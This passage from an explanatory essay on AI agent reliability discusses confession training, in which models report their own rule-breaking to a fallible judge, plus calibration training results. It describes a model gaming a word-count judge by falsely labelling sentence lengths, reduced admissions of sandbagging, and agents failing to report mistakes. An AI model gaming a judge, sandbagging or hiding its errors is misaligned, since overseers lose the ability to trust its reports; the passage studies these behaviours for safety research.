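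The judge is fallible, so a model might learn to deceive it. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty will usually be easier. They imagine a programming problem that the model has a 10% chance of solving and a 50% chance of faking successfully, so faking earns more reward on the task. But in its confession, the model can point to the trick it used. If the judge accepts true confessions more than half the time, telling the truth earns more reward than a lie that works half the time.

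They tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter with alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge got worse at spotting violations during training. The same judge also rewarded the confessions, yet the confessions became nearly 100% accurate.

In later tests on other kinds of misconduct, a newer version of the training made models more likely to admit that bad behaviour had caused them to miss an objective, though results varied between tests. In a test for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), admissions appeared to become less complete, although Barak and colleagues attribute most of the decline to borderline cases. Their post, which they call informal and speculative, comes from the company that developed the method.

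For agent reliability, the most important limitation is that models confessed less often when they had failed through confusion than when they had knowingly broken the rules. An agent that refunds the Boston booking because it believes the customer meant Boston doesn't know it has anything to confess. OpenAI can use the method in any training environment because the judge doesn't need to know the correct answer, but a judge without that answer may miss the same mistake. Confession training looks more promising for an agent that notices it made the wrong refund and doesn't report it.

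### Whether companies already train for calibration

Rabanser and colleagues guessed that companies deliberately trained recent models for calibration. This is unconfirmed, but Hathidara's results make it plausible. Training on confidence greatly improved calibration but improved discrimination much less, which is the pattern Rabanser and colleagues found in commercial models.

Rising accuracy explains some of that pattern, as with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but not all of it. The agent with the highest overall reliability has a calibration score well above its accuracy, so it must have learned to report less than full confidence. Its developer may have trained it to do so, or this may be a side effect of training it to express doubt in ordinary conversation.

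Hathidara's results also suggest that discrimination has progressed less because it is hard to improve, not just because companies have neglected it. The Brier reward is higher when an agent recognises which attempts will fail, but on ALFWorld the agent still didn't learn to do this. It is less clear whether consistency is also hard to improve, because few published experiments have tried to train for it.
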